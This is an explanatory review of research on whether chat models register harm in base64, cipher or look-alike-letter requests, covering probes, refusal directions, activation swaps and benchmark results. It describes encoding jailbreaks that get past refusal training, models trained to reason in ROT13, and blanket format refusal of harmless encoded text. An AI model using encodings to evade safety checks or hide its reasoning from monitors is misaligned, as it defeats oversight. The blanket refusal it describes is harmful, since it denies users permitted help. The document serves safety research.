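# Whether Language Models Internally Register Harm in Encoded Requests

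## Encoded requests, refusal, and how activations are read

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. A chat model is a language model that its developers have trained further to answer users and to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. A model that refuses a dangerous request in plain English may answer the same request when the user converts it to base64 (a standard way of writing any data in letters and digits) or puts it through a cipher. The model may not register the harm internally, or it may register the harm and still not refuse. The answer alone doesn't show which happened. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* that the right fix depends on the cause. If the model represents the harm but nothing acts on it, developers should work on the link between recognition and refusal. If the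 encoding degrades the representation itself, they need more or better safety data.

### What an encoding does to the input

An encoded request is a request whose letters the user has transformed by a reversible rule. A harmless one will do as an example.

| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Plain text | bake a cake |
| Base64 | YmFrZSBhIGNha2U= |
| Each letter moved three places along the alphabet | ednh d fdnh |

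Base64 encodes text three characters at a time, regardless of where words begin. It turns "bak" into YmFr, "e a" into ZSBh, " ca" into IGNh and "ke" into a2U=, where the equals sign fills out the short last group. Both "bake" and "cake" contain "ake", but the base64 string has no repeated run of characters because those letters fall at different places within their groups. The shift cipher preserves spaces and word lengths, and the two long words still share an ending, "dnh". A third kind of encoding replaces letters with look-alikes from another alphabet. The version that Zhang and colleagues used swaps 21 Latin letters for Cyrillic ones, and a person reading the result on a screen would notice little difference.

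The model receives text as tokens rather than letters. A tokenizer first cuts the text into these tokens, which are chunks that each have a number in a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up an embedding for each number, a long list of numerical values that partly captures the token's meaning. Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026), in *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, explain that every common way of building the vocabulary relies on how often strings occur in a body of training text. In the most widely used method, byte-pair encoding, the vocabulary starts from single characters, and an algorithm keeps merging the most frequent adjacent pair until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. According to *VocabTailor* (2025), GPT-4, Llama, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek all have tokenizers of this type. Such a tokenizer therefore keeps frequent words whole and splits unusual strings into several tokens.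 In an example from *CASHEWS* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious software packages, "Hello World" makes two tokens, while the shorter string "_0x50e6" makes six. The splits also vary between models, and Roberts and colleagues counted from four to nine tokens for "antidisestablishmentarianism".

"Bake a cake" becomes roughly one token per word, and each token is common in the model's training text. The base64 version becomes a string of fragments, perhaps "Ym", "Fr", "ZS" and so on, depending on the tokenizer. The input no longer contains the token for "cake" or its embedding, so later stages of the model have to reconstruct anything about cakes from the fragments if it is to play a part in the computation.

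Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) measured this effect in *Broken-Token*. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, a 613-character passage took 128 tokens in plain English and 294 after each letter was shifted three places in the alphabet, a fall from about 4.8 characters per token to 2.1. For each of four tokenizers, a single cut-off between 2.7 and 2.9 average characters per token separated encoded from plain prompts with at least 99.7% accuracy, on about 120,000 prompts covering five encodings. Look-alike letters have a similar effect, and Zhang and colleagues report a roughly fourfold rise in tokens per character. An encoded request is therefore easy to recognize as unusual from its tokens alone, and a model could respond to that, for instance by refusing, without decoding any of the content.

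### Layers, activations and the end of the prompt

After the lookup, the embeddings pass through a stack of layers, a few dozen of them in a mid-sized model. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, set out the standard arithmetic. Write x for the vector (the list of numbers) at token position i when a layer begins. The layer makes two additions to it:

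x′ = x + Attention(the vectors at positions 1 to i)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The next layer starts from x″. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a small network that works on one position at a time. Every component adds its output to a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. The vector at one token and one layer is an *activation*, or hidden state, and in Llama-2-7B it has 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each possible next token.

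Attention is the only component that carries information from one position to another. It consists of many attention heads, each with its own learned rule for which positions to draw on and what to copy from them. Qwen3-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters, has 1,152 heads. A head at position i can draw only on that position and earlier ones.

This one-way flow is the main reason researchers look for refusal at the end of the prompt. An activation can reflect only the text up to its position, so only activations at the end can reflect the whole request. Chat software also adds a few fixed tokens after the user's words to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. Because these tokens are the same for every request, any difference between two requests' activations at the same token must come from the text before it. *COSMIC* (2025) gives two reasons for reading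 activations at these positions: the activations hold less information about the specific concepts in the request, and they coincide with the computation that prepares the first token of the answer.

There is some evidence that refusal does take shape there. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, report that when they removed the closing markers, chat models refused harmful instructions much less often. They infer, cautiously, that refusal forms at those tokens in some cases. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, compared the last token of the prompt with the first token of the answer in Qwen3-8B. Layer by layer, the push towards refusal had nearly the same profile at both, so the signal is present before the model has written anything. (The match does not identify the component that produces the signal, as Frank notes.)

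The convention of reading activations at the last token of the prompt suits models that answer immediately. It is less clearly suited to reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) therefore extracts refusal directions from both the end of the prompt and the whole reasoning trace. Encoded requests raise the same doubt for ordinary models. If a model can work out the meaning only by writing out the decoded text, the last token of the prompt is too early to look for a reaction to that meaning.

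### Directions, probes and AUROC

The simplest way to find harm in a list of 4,096 numbers is to compare averages. A list of two numbers is enough to show how this works.

Suppose three harmful prompts give the activations (4, 1), (5, 3) and (3, 2) at some layer, with mean (4, 2). Three harmless prompts give (1, 2), (2, 0) and (0, 1), with mean (1, 1). Subtracting the harmless mean from the harmful mean gives (3, 1), the difference-in-means direction. A *direction* is a fixed vector like this one, and it is meant to point from harmless to harmful. Arditi and colleagues computed such vectors from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, one for every layer and every closing token, and then selected the one that worked best in tests on further prompts.

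The *projection* measures how far a new activation lies along the direction. It is calculated by multiplying the matching entries and adding the products, so the activation (3, 1) scores 3×3 + 1×1 = 10. Researchers often shrink the direction to length 1 first, which changes the units but not the ranking of prompts. The table applies the direction to six new prompts. Its last column is for a hypothetical encoding that moves every activation by (−2, 0).

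| New prompt | Activation | Score | Score after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | (3, 1) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful B | (4, 0) | 12 | 6 |
| Harmful C | (1, 2) | 5 | −1 |
| Harmless D | (2, 1) | 7 | 1 |
| Harmless E | (0, 2) | 2 | −4 |
| Harmless F | (1, 0) | 3 | −3 |

Researchers usually summarize such scores with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. Of the nine pairs of a harmful and a harmless prompt here, the harmful one scores higher in all except C against D, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

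After the move, every score is lower by six, but the AUROC is still 0.89 because the order has not changed. A threshold at 9, halfway between the scores of the two original means, catches A and B before the move and nothing afterwards. A high AUROC on encoded requests would therefore show that harmful and harmless requests remain distinguishable along the direction, but not that the signal is as strong as the one that leads to refusal in plain text. That strength matters if the rest of the model responds to the level of the signal.

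A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and compares it with a threshold. The weights can come from the difference-in-means direction, but researchers more often fit them by logistic regression, which adjusts the weights to sort the training examples as well as possible. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that a fitted direction can separate the classes better because fitting uses every training activation, while difference-in-means uses only the two class averages. However, *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) describes how logistic regression can tilt away from the direction that carries a feature in order to cancel out another feature that overlaps with it.

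Probe scores also need controls. In the requests that Zhang and colleagues used, the harmful ones average 86 characters and the harmless ones 74. Length alone gives an AUROC of 0.654, so a probe that scored 0.65 on those requests might have detected only length. Frank reports that probes for politically sensitive content reached 100% accuracy, but so did probes trained on randomly shuffled labels. With thousands of numbers per activation and few examples, a probe can fit almost any labelling. The probes were therefore trained on all but one category of political topic and tested on the one left out. Those trained on the real labels kept 91–100% accuracy, while those trained on shuffled labels fell to chance.

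### Readable and used

A probe that passes every such control shows only that an observer can read the information from the activation, not that the model uses it.

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) trained probes to read people's birth years from the activations of Llama-2-7B, then tested whether the probes' directions affected the year the model gave. For example, while the model processed the name of someone born in the 1920s, they would replace the activation's component along the probe's direction with the component from the name of someone born in the 1980s. If the model uses that direction for birth year, its predicted decade should move towards the 1980s.

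Intervening with the probe that best fit the data hardly changed the prediction. The mean squared error, in decades, was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A second probe, which penalised large weights, fit the data less well but reduced the error to 7.1. A direction trained directly on the outcome of such replacements reduced it to 6.4. The first probe failed because of how ordinary least squares sets weights. Along each independent axis of variation in the activations, the weight is the covariance with the target divided by the variance. An axis along which activations barely vary can therefore receive a very large weight from a slight correlation, whether or not the model uses that axis.

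Testing on fresh examples would have exposed the bad probe in Llama-2-7B, where its error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on names it had not been fitted to. It would not have done so in a small transformer trained on an artificial task. The least-squares probe there still decoded held-out examples about ten times more accurately than its rival, even though interventions along its direction had virtually no effect on the output. Accuracy is therefore no substitute for an intervention. Both experiments concern numerical quantities, and the theory does not cover the binary classification that harm probes perform, so these results can't be used to estimate how often harm probes go wrong.

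In an *intervention*, researchers change an activation and record what happens to the output. They can add or remove a direction, which is how Arditi and colleagues found a single direction that governs refusal in 13 chat models. An *activation swap* replaces part of the activations on one input with the corresponding part from another. In the two-number example, the harmless prompt D has activation (2, 1) and score 7, and the harmful prompt B has score 12. Giving D the same score as B means adding half of (3, 1) to D's activation, which becomes (3.5, 1.5). The part of the activation at right angles to the direction does not change. The copied score comes from a real input. Emneby and colleagues chose swaps partly for this reason, because interventions that force activations to unnatural values can trigger pathways that the model never normally uses.

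Frank swaps the whole output of one attention head between matched sensitive and innocuous prompts. In the *necessity* test, the model processes the sensitive prompt with one head's output taken from the innocuous prompt. If the model's behaviour shifts towards the innocuous case, the head's original output contributed to the difference in behaviour. In the *sufficiency* test, the model processes the innocuous prompt with the head's output taken from the sensitive one, to test whether that output alone can start a shift towards the sensitive case. Frank measures the shift by how probable the model makes a fixed continuation, and expresses it as a share of the gap between the two prompts without a swap.

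Single heads have small effects. In Phi-4-mini, the strongest candidate accounted for 3.4% of the gap in the necessity test and 3.3% in the sufficiency test. When Frank disabled that head, the model still refused all 30 prompts, and an intervention on 26 heads across several layers reduced refusals only to 18. A swap can therefore show that a component causally affects some internal quantity without showing whether it determines the model's output.

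To apply the method to encoded requests, researchers run the model on the encoded version, insert some of its activations from the plain version, and check whether the refusal signal returns. If it does, those activations contained something the encoded run lacked, which a probe score cannot show.

### Mismatched generalization

The best-known explanation of why models fail to refuse encoded requests predates most of this work and does not use activations. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, and proposed that many refusal failures come from *mismatched generalization*. Developers first train a model on a huge, varied body of text, then train it to be safe on a much narrower range of examples, so its abilities extend to inputs that the safety training never covered. Their clearest example was Base64. They argued that large models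 likely learn it during the first stage and that safety training likely includes nothing so unnatural, so a model could plausibly follow the encoded instruction without refusing.

Wei and colleagues hedge their explanation appropriately, since they worked through a chat interface without access to the models' weights and their evidence consists of prompts and answers. Their explanation, which concerns the coverage of training data, gives a good reason to expect refusal to fail on encoded inputs, but it does not identify the step at which the failure happens. After safety training on plain text, a model might represent the harm in a base64 request well but never have connected that representation to refusal for encoded inputs. It might equally be that the model barely represents the harm.

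The premise that the model can handle the encoding also needs checking for each model. *Demystifying Cipher-Following in Large Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Gross, Kaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four models could write common words in base64 without intermediate reasoning, counting only exact matches. GPT-5 got 30 out of 30, Gemma 2 9B got 16, Qwen 3 8B got one and Llama 3.1 8B got none. Writing base64 is probably harder than reading it, and some of the failures were off by only a character or two, so these scores do not show how well the smaller models can read it. They still make it harder to apply the 2023 explanation to those models, which are the ones whose activations outside researchers can inspect. A small model that fails to refuse an encoded request may have recovered nothing from it, recovered the meaning too late to affect refusal, formed only a weak harm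 signal, or formed a strong one that had no effect on the answer. Mismatched generalization is compatible with all four possibilities.

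## What can fail between reading a request and refusing it

### Four explanations of a missed refusal

A refusal counts as missed only if the model refuses the same request in plain text, because otherwise the encoding had no refusal to prevent. Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, found that Mistral 7B gave harmful help on 91% of harmful requests in plain English. A harmful answer from that model to an encoded request therefore need not be the result of the encoding.

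To refuse a request because of its content, a model has to recover the request's meaning and form a *harm signal*, which is whatever in the activations separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The harm signal then has to produce a *refusal signal*, which is whatever in the activations pushes the output towards refusing. For plain text, the refusal signal appears to form at the end of the prompt, in certain layers that the definitions below call the decision point.

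- *Not read*: no activation, at any layer or position, carries the meaning of the request.
- *Read too late*: the meaning appears only after the decision point, either in later layers or while the model is writing its answer.
- *Weakened*: the meaning appears in time and produces a harm signal, but the signal is below the level at which the model refuses plain requests.
- *Unused*: the harm signal appears in time and is as strong as in plain requests that the model refuses, but no refusal signal follows.

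A model that refuses a harmful request in plain text may fail to refuse the same request when it is encoded, for several reasons. It may not decode the request, and so respond to something else (not read). It may decode the harmful content too late to refuse (read too late). It may register the harm too weakly to trigger a refusal (weakened). Or it may decode the request fully but still comply, because it learned to refuse only plain-text requests (unused).

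Evidence from plain text suggests that a model can recognise harm without refusing the request, which makes the "unused" case plausible. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the individual weights that matter most when a model detects harm, explains it, refuses a request or produces a harmful answer, and found four largely separate sets. The paper describes refusal as a gate that safety training places in front of abilities it leaves mostly unchanged. Such a gate could fail to respond to an encoded request even if the model still detected the harm.

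A model that recovers "cake" but not "bake" from an encoded "bake a cake" has recovered the topic but not the request. Harmful requests often share a topic with harmless ones, so a sensible rule is to count a request as read only if the model has recovered enough to tell it from a harmless request on the same topic. A model that writes out the decoded request and then refuses has read it after the end of the prompt, but still in time to refuse. "Read too late" applies only when the recovered meaning no longer changes the answer.

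Whether a harm signal counts as weakened or unused depends on how strong it must be to trigger a refusal. Suppose a model refuses plain requests whenever the signal is above 8. If it fails to refuse an encoded request, the signal was weakened if it scored 4 and unused if it scored 10. Real models have no such clean threshold, and the same score may mean different things on encoded and plain text. A more reliable test is to raise the signal to its plain-text level and see whether the model then refuses. A signal can also be both late and weakened, and two requests to the same model can fail for different reasons.

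### Refusals triggered by the format

*Format refusal* is a refusal triggered by the input's appearance rather than its content. A model that refuses every encoded request also refuses harmless ones. On an evaluation that contains only harmful requests, it scores the same as a model that decodes each request and refuses only the harmful ones.

Comparing refusals of harmful and harmless encoded requests shows whether they depend on the content or only on the format. The *harm gap* is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on matched harmless requests in the same format. A model that refuses 90% of harmful base64 requests and 5% of harmless ones has a gap of 85 percentage points, so it is responding to something correlated with harm. If it refuses 90% and 88%, the gap is only two points, and the 90% refusal rate is not evidence that it recognised harm.

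For *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, Sweigart (2026) sent several chat models a greeting in ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places. The greeting asked the model to call him Christopher if it understood the text. In the chat with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a safety filter paused the conversation. The pause resembles a format refusal because the content was harmless, but it came from the filter rather than the model. A single message isn't enough to tell whether the filter reacted to the cipher or misjudged the decoded words. A researcher who tests a commercial model through its chat interface could easily record such a pause as the model's own refusal.

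### What each explanation predicts

The table lists the expected results of five measurements. "Restoring" means copying activations from the model's run on the plain version of a request into its run on the encoded version.

| Explanation | Decoding accuracy when asked | Harm signal by layer | Refusal signal | Effect of restoring a plain-text activation | Refusal of harmless encoded text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
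| Not read | Near zero | None at any layer | Low | Refusal returns if the swap comes before the decision point | Low |
| Read too late | Can be high | None until after the decision point | Low | Refusal returns if the swap comes before the decision point | Low |
| Weakened | Partial or high | In time, but below the plain-text level | Low or slightly raised | Refusal returns once the harm signal reaches its plain-text level | Low |
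| Unused | High | In time and at the plain-text level | Low | Restoring the harm signal changes nothing; restoring the refusal signal works | Low |
| Format refusal | Anything, including zero | Anything, including none | High for harmful and harmless requests | Little change, as the model already refuses | High |

No single column distinguishes all five rows. High decoding accuracy rules out "not read" but not the other three explanations of a missed refusal. Low accuracy is weaker evidence for "not read" than it seems, because a model might pick up the gist of a string that it can't spell out.

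A probe's AUROC reflects only how the probe ranks the requests, so it does not distinguish a weakened signal from an unused one. A probe at one middle layer performs at chance both for a model that never recovers the meaning and for one that recovers it ten layers later. The refusal signal is low in all four kinds of missed refusal, so it helps only to identify format refusal. Refusals of harmless encoded text also help only to identify format refusal.

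Swaps are more informative, but the result depends on what the researchers swap. The whole activation at the end of a plain harmful prompt already includes the refusal signal, so copying all of it into the encoded run could bring refusal back under any of the four explanations. Researchers have to restore the harm signal alone to tell a weakened signal from an unused one. Even then, a swap doesn't show whether the encoded run recovers the meaning by itself at some later point, which they need to know to separate "not read" from "read too late".

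The remedy also depends on the explanation. If a model can't read an encoding, further training to refuse harmful content in plain text won't help, but software that decodes the input first would give the model text it could refuse. If the model works out the meaning too late, a second check during the answer could catch the harmful request. If the harm signal is too weak, developers can add safety data, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, or lower the level that triggers refusal and accept more refusals of harmless requests. If the signal is present but unused, a probe could flag the request even when the model answers it, which makes this the easiest case for an outside monitor. The same probe would be useless on a request the model had not read. Training on harmful encoded requests alone could lead a model to refuse everything in that format, so developers would need to include harmless encoded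 requests as well.

### Small models that cannot decode

If a model gives a specific, useful answer to a harmful encoded request, it must have recovered the request's meaning at some stage. The "not read" explanation can therefore cover only answers that miss the point of the request, which are common among small open models.

Orgad and colleagues considered base64 and ROT13 as ways of getting harmful answers out of the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. None of the three models could decode ROT13, and Llama-3.1-8B couldn't decode base64 either. Orgad and colleagues left out those tests for this reason and gave no decoding rates. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that, on a cipher with a shift of 12 places, Llama-3.1-8B produced no exact matches under any of three test conditions, while GPT-4o reached 36% in its best one.

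The two Qwen models stayed in the base64 test. A classifier scored their answers from 0 (a refusal or harmless content) to 1 (full harmful help). The 14B model averaged 0.139 and the 32B model 0.112, compared with 0.088 and 0.095 for plain English requests from the same collection. The rise is small and comes from a minority of answers. About a fifth scored above 0.3, the level at which Orgad and colleagues count an answer as harmful output. The models must have read the requests behind those answers, because they could not have given relevant help without understanding them.

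Maddula directly measured failures of reading. Maddula made six altered versions of each of 300 harmful requests and gave all 2,100 prompts, including the originals, to five open models with three to nine billion parameters. A much larger model then sorted most of the 10,500 responses into four outcomes: harmful compliance, safe response, comprehension failure and indeterminate. A *comprehension failure* is a response that shows the model misunderstood the prompt. The model may carry out a different task, treat a harmful instruction as a harmless question, or declare readable text unreadable.

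The table gives the rate of comprehension failure for four of the seven versions. Leetspeak replaces letters with digits, so "bake a cake" becomes "b4k3 4 c4k3". The base64 prompts also had a template around the encoded text that asked the model to decode the text and act on it.

| Model | Plain text | Look-alike letters | Leetspeak | Base64 with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 0% | 3% | 16% |
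| Gemma 3 4B | 0% | 2% | 16% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | 1% | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 10% | 42% | 92% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 18% | 84% | 97% |
| All five | 0.3% | 6% | 36% | 66% |

Harmful compliance fell from 22.9% in plain text to 2.4% in leetspeak and 0.1% in base64. Most of the drop in base64 came from comprehension failures, which someone counting only harmful answers would mistake for greater safety. The five models gave 343 harmful answers in plain text. When the same requests arrived in base64, 299 of those cases became comprehension failures and only 34 became safe responses.

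In many of the failures, the model wrote that it had decoded the string and then answered a harmless request it had made up. Mistral 7B responded to one request about attacking a database with a recipe for tomato sauce, and Gemma 3 4B answered a request about making a chemical with plans for a pineapple-themed birthday party. A model's statement that it has decoded a request is therefore poor evidence that it has. GPT-4o made a smaller mistake of this kind in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*. Asked to shift each letter of "udnler coptzh" back three places, it gave "ranker zlmqwe". The second word is right, but the first should have been "rakibo", and the model instead produced an English word that starts with the same two letters.

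The comprehension failure rates are probably somewhat too high. A human annotator checked 29 responses that the automatic judge had labelled as comprehension failures on leetspeak, base64 and mixed prompts, and agreed with 19 of the labels. If the same share held for base64 alone, its failure rate would drop from 66% to about 43%, still far above the 0.3% for plain text. The models also ran in a compressed 4-bit form, which may have worsened their comprehension. The altered prompts included emojis or extra wording, so the comparison with plain text doesn't isolate the effect of the encoding.

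Llama 3.1 8B is an exception. Its failure rate on base64 was only 27%, with no harmful compliance, and about 73% of its responses counted as safe. But Orgad and colleagues found that it couldn't decode base64, and in tests by Gross and colleagues it failed to write any of 30 common words in base64. The most likely explanation is format refusal. Maddula deliberately counted short refusals as safe, while noting that they don't show whether the model recovered the full meaning. A model that refuses anything in base64, or reacts to the template's request to decode and obey, would get a high safety score without decoding any of the request. The study included no harmless encoded prompts, so its results can't confirm this explanation.

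Gemma 2 9B's results are harder to interpret. It gave safe responses to 83% of the base64 prompts, and it had written 16 of the 30 words correctly in Gross and colleagues' test, so it may have read some of the requests and refused them because of their content. It also produced the only two harmful answers to base64 prompts in the evaluation.

None of this extends to the largest models. *base64bench*, which tested encoding and decoding on material ranging from ordinary paragraphs to random strings, found that many leading models of 2025 could decode base64 fairly well without tools or written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 did best. Sweigart concluded that even fast chat models without extended reasoning could read ROT13. "Not read" is therefore a plausible explanation for models of the size that outside researchers usually study, but a much weaker one for the models most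 people use.

### How models rebuild words from pieces

For models that can decode a request, we next need to know where in the computation the plain words appear. *base64bench* does not settle how models handle base64 internally. The best evidence on a related process concerns ordinary words that a tokenizer has split into pieces.

*From Tokens to Words* (2024) describes how a model joins the pieces of a split word, such as "unhappiness" split into "un", "h" and "appiness". Attention first carries information from the earlier pieces to the last one, and the MLP layers then retrieve a representation of the whole word. Most of this happens in early to middle layers, and it doesn't always work. For 23% of the split words, the researchers could not read the word from the activations at its last piece. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) found the same two steps and showed that a linear readout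 from early layers reveals whether the joining has succeeded. Its method compares a split word with the same word as a single token, so it can't test the rare words and technical terms that never have a token of their own.

Models can rebuild words from pieces smaller than tokenizers normally produce. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) tested models on text fed in one character at a time, and every model rebuilt a substantial fraction of the usual word tokens in its hidden states. The measure counts a word as recovered if it is found anywhere in the sequence, so it may overstate the recovery.

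These experiments all use the correct letters, but a cipher must be decoded before the model can start joining letters into words. In an example from *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), "FDW" becomes "CAT" when each letter moves back three places. Decoding is harder if the tokenizer has merged "FD" into one token, because the model must then have learned which letters that token contains. A network designed for decoding can avoid this difficulty. *ALICE* (2025), a transformer that only solves substitution ciphers, attends to the whole text in both directions and averages its representations of every occurrence of a symbol before choosing a letter for it. A general chat model has no such averaging step, and at each position it can use only the text so far.

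Older evidence suggests that models have internal features specifically for base64. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic broke down the activations of a one-layer transformer into *features*, directions that are each active on only a small share of inputs. One feature responded to base64 when they used 512 features, and three did when they used 4,096. Two of those three divided the characters roughly into letters and digits. The third responded to base64 strings that encode readable text rather than other data. One clue was its strong response to ICAgICAg, which decodes to six spaces.

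A one-layer model is very unlikely to decode base64. More plausibly, it has learned which fragments tend to occur when the encoded data is text. The same problem applies to harm probes. Every request that starts with "bake" starts with YmFr in base64, so a probe, or the model itself, could learn to associate YmFr with baking without decoding anything. A harm signal on base64 requests is good evidence of decoding only if the test requests don't share such fragments with the training requests.

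Two studies from 2025 looked for unencoded words inside models that were working with a cipher. Both used the *logit lens*, which takes an activation from a middle layer, skips the remaining layers, and applies the model's final step. This shows which tokens would rank highest if the model produced its output from that layer.

Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write its reasoning in ROT13. While the model was producing an encoded word, the logit lens often showed the English word. This worked best around layer 58 of 80, and much less well at layer 40. So the model had the English word first and converted it to ROT13 in the last layers. Reading ROT13 requires the reverse conversion, and the same layer numbers can't be assumed to apply. Fang and Marks acknowledge that the training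 may have encouraged this route, since the model learned from ROT13 versions of its own English reasoning. They had to train a model because Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models of 30 and 32 billion parameters would not produce legible ROT13 when prompted.

The other study does concern reading, but its evidence for decoding is weaker. In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) swapped whole words for unrelated ones, so that "school" might become "apple" throughout, and gave models solved examples with the same swaps. In a comparison condition, each occurrence of a word got a different random replacement, which makes decoding impossible. Given 20 examples, Llama 3.1 8B correctly judged whether a product review was positive 72.3% of the time under consistent swaps and 64.7% under random ones. Consistent swaps gave higher accuracy in 13 of 16 combinations of model and task,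 usually by a few points, and the advantage was no larger for a 70-billion-parameter model than for the 8-billion one.

A model can get that advantage without recovering the original words. If "love" always becomes "today", it can learn from the examples that "today" goes with positive reviews. The logit-lens result has a similar weakness. With more examples, Llama 3.1 8B came to rank the replacement above the original at the position just before a swapped word. Fang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is starting to understand the cipher, though they call the trend weak. But the result shows that the model predicts "apple" where the original text had "school". The experiment did not test whether "school" appears in the activations after the model reads "apple", which would show that it had recovered the plain text.

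### Decoding on request and decoding in time

A model that decodes base64 accurately when asked may still not represent an encoded request's meaning when it decides whether to refuse, because it produces text one token at a time. Each new token takes one *forward pass*, a single run through all the layers, and the model then adds that token to its input for the next pass.

Suppose a user asks a model to decode YmFrZSBhIGNha2U=. To write "bake", the model needs to convert only the first six characters. It can decode " a" in the next pass and " cake" in a later one, so the work is spread over several passes. Each decoded word also goes back in at the first layer as an ordinary token. The model can then process "bake a cake" as if the user had typed it, using every layer to work out what it means.

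For the meaning of an encoded request to affect refusal at the end of the prompt, the model must convert the fragments into letters, join the letters into words and combine the words into a request. It must do this before the layers where refusal is decided, because a layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. Orgad and colleagues localised refusal of plain requests to a short run of consecutive layers. If the meaning of an encoded request emerges only after those layers, the model may start its answer without a refusal signal, even if it can write out the plain text from the next token onwards.

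A model may also fail to decode a string that it would decode if asked to translate it. GPT-4o's results also depended on writing out the steps. In one example from *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, it decoded a shift cipher correctly after listing every letter with its replacement. It made a mistake when it had to encode a phrase and gave the answer immediately. A model that can translate encoded text may still be unable to work with the content in its encoded form. Guo, summarising experiments from *All Code, No Thought*, reports that reasoning in moderately difficult ciphers gave models no benefit on maths problems, although they could translate those ciphers into English.

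A model could still decode the request in time. Base64 encodes each group of three letters separately, so the model could convert all the groups in parallel while it reads the prompt. Its original training somewhat favors this, because working out the plain text so far makes the next fragment of base64 easier to predict. To find out whether a particular model does this, researchers have to look for the plain words in activations from the prompt alone, before the first token of the answer and below the layers where refusal forms.

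## Whether refusals of encoded text respond to harm or to format

Measuring the harm gap requires only refusal counts and a matched set of harmless requests in the same encoding, but few evaluations include such a set.

### Evaluations that send only harmful requests

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a safety-training method and tests it on five open models, using harmful requests in base64, in ROT13 and with the vowels removed. The average share of requests that drew a harmful answer fell from 1.3% to 0.1%, which the paper presents as robustness. But the rate on ROT13 was zero both before and after the training. One of the models was Qwen2.5-14B, whose chat version could not decode ROT13 in tests by Orgad and colleagues, so the model may have scored zero only because it couldn't read the requests. Almost all of the improvement came from the requests without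 vowels, which are probably the easiest of the three to read.

*SORRY-Bench* (2024), which compares refusals across more than 50 models, has a similar limitation. It rewrites its unsafe instructions in 20 ways, including some encodings, and all 8,800 resulting prompts are unsafe.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether any of eleven papers on attacks that transform the input, or either of two benchmarks of excessive refusal, had measured false alarms on transformed harmless text. Only *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* (Handa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had. Neither benchmark mentions encodings. Wei and colleagues (2023) included one harmless question (the answer is a unicorn) as a control, but they used it to check whether a model could still answer questions under each attack. Claude v1.3 refused this question when the attack involved role play.

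### Four models and 200 requests

To measure what an encoding does to the harm gap, Zhang and colleagues compared the gap with and without it:

gap lost = harm gap in plain text − harm gap in encoded text

The study tested four open chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. The requests came from JailbreakBench, a public collection that pairs each of 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same theme, such as defamation, so a model can't tell the two sets apart by topic. The encoded requests used look-alike letters inside a template, and another model, GPT-5 mini, judged whether each response was a refusal.

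| Model | Plain: harmful refused | Plain: harmless refused | Plain gap (points) | Encoded: harmful refused | Encoded: harmless refused | Encoded gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 82 | 99% | 99% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 81 | 91% | 30% | 61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 79 | 93% | 48% | 45 |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 37 | 91% | 63% | 28 |

The four models refused encoded harmful requests at similar rates, within eight points of each other, compared with 57 in plain text. Four identical models would typically differ by about four points by chance alone. The models differed much more on harmless requests, of which Llama refused 99% and Qwen 30%. Llama also had the highest refusal rate on harmful requests, so it would look safest on those alone, even though its refusals had no relation to harm.

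Mistral's results are the clearest evidence that a high refusal rate need not come from recognizing harm. Mistral refused 38% of harmful requests in plain text and 91% in look-alike letters. Disguising the letters is unlikely to have made the harm easier to recognize, and Mistral also refused 63% of harmless requests in look-alike letters, so most of the increase probably came from the format.

Llama's gap shrank by 82 points (95% confidence interval 74 to 90), Tülu's by 34 (20 to 48) and Qwen's by 20 (7 to 33). Mistral's shrank by 9 points, which could be chance because the interval (−6 to 24) includes zero.

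### Could the models read the requests?

A small gap would mean little if the models couldn't read the text, or if they read the harmful requests better than the harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked each model, in a separate prompt, to decode and restate every request. With look-alike letters, all four models succeeded on at least 88% of the harmful requests. In 15 of the 16 combinations of model and encoding, success rates on the harmful and harmless sets differed by at most two percentage points. The exception was look-alike letters with Tülu, which restated 88% of the harmful requests and 78% of the harmless ones.

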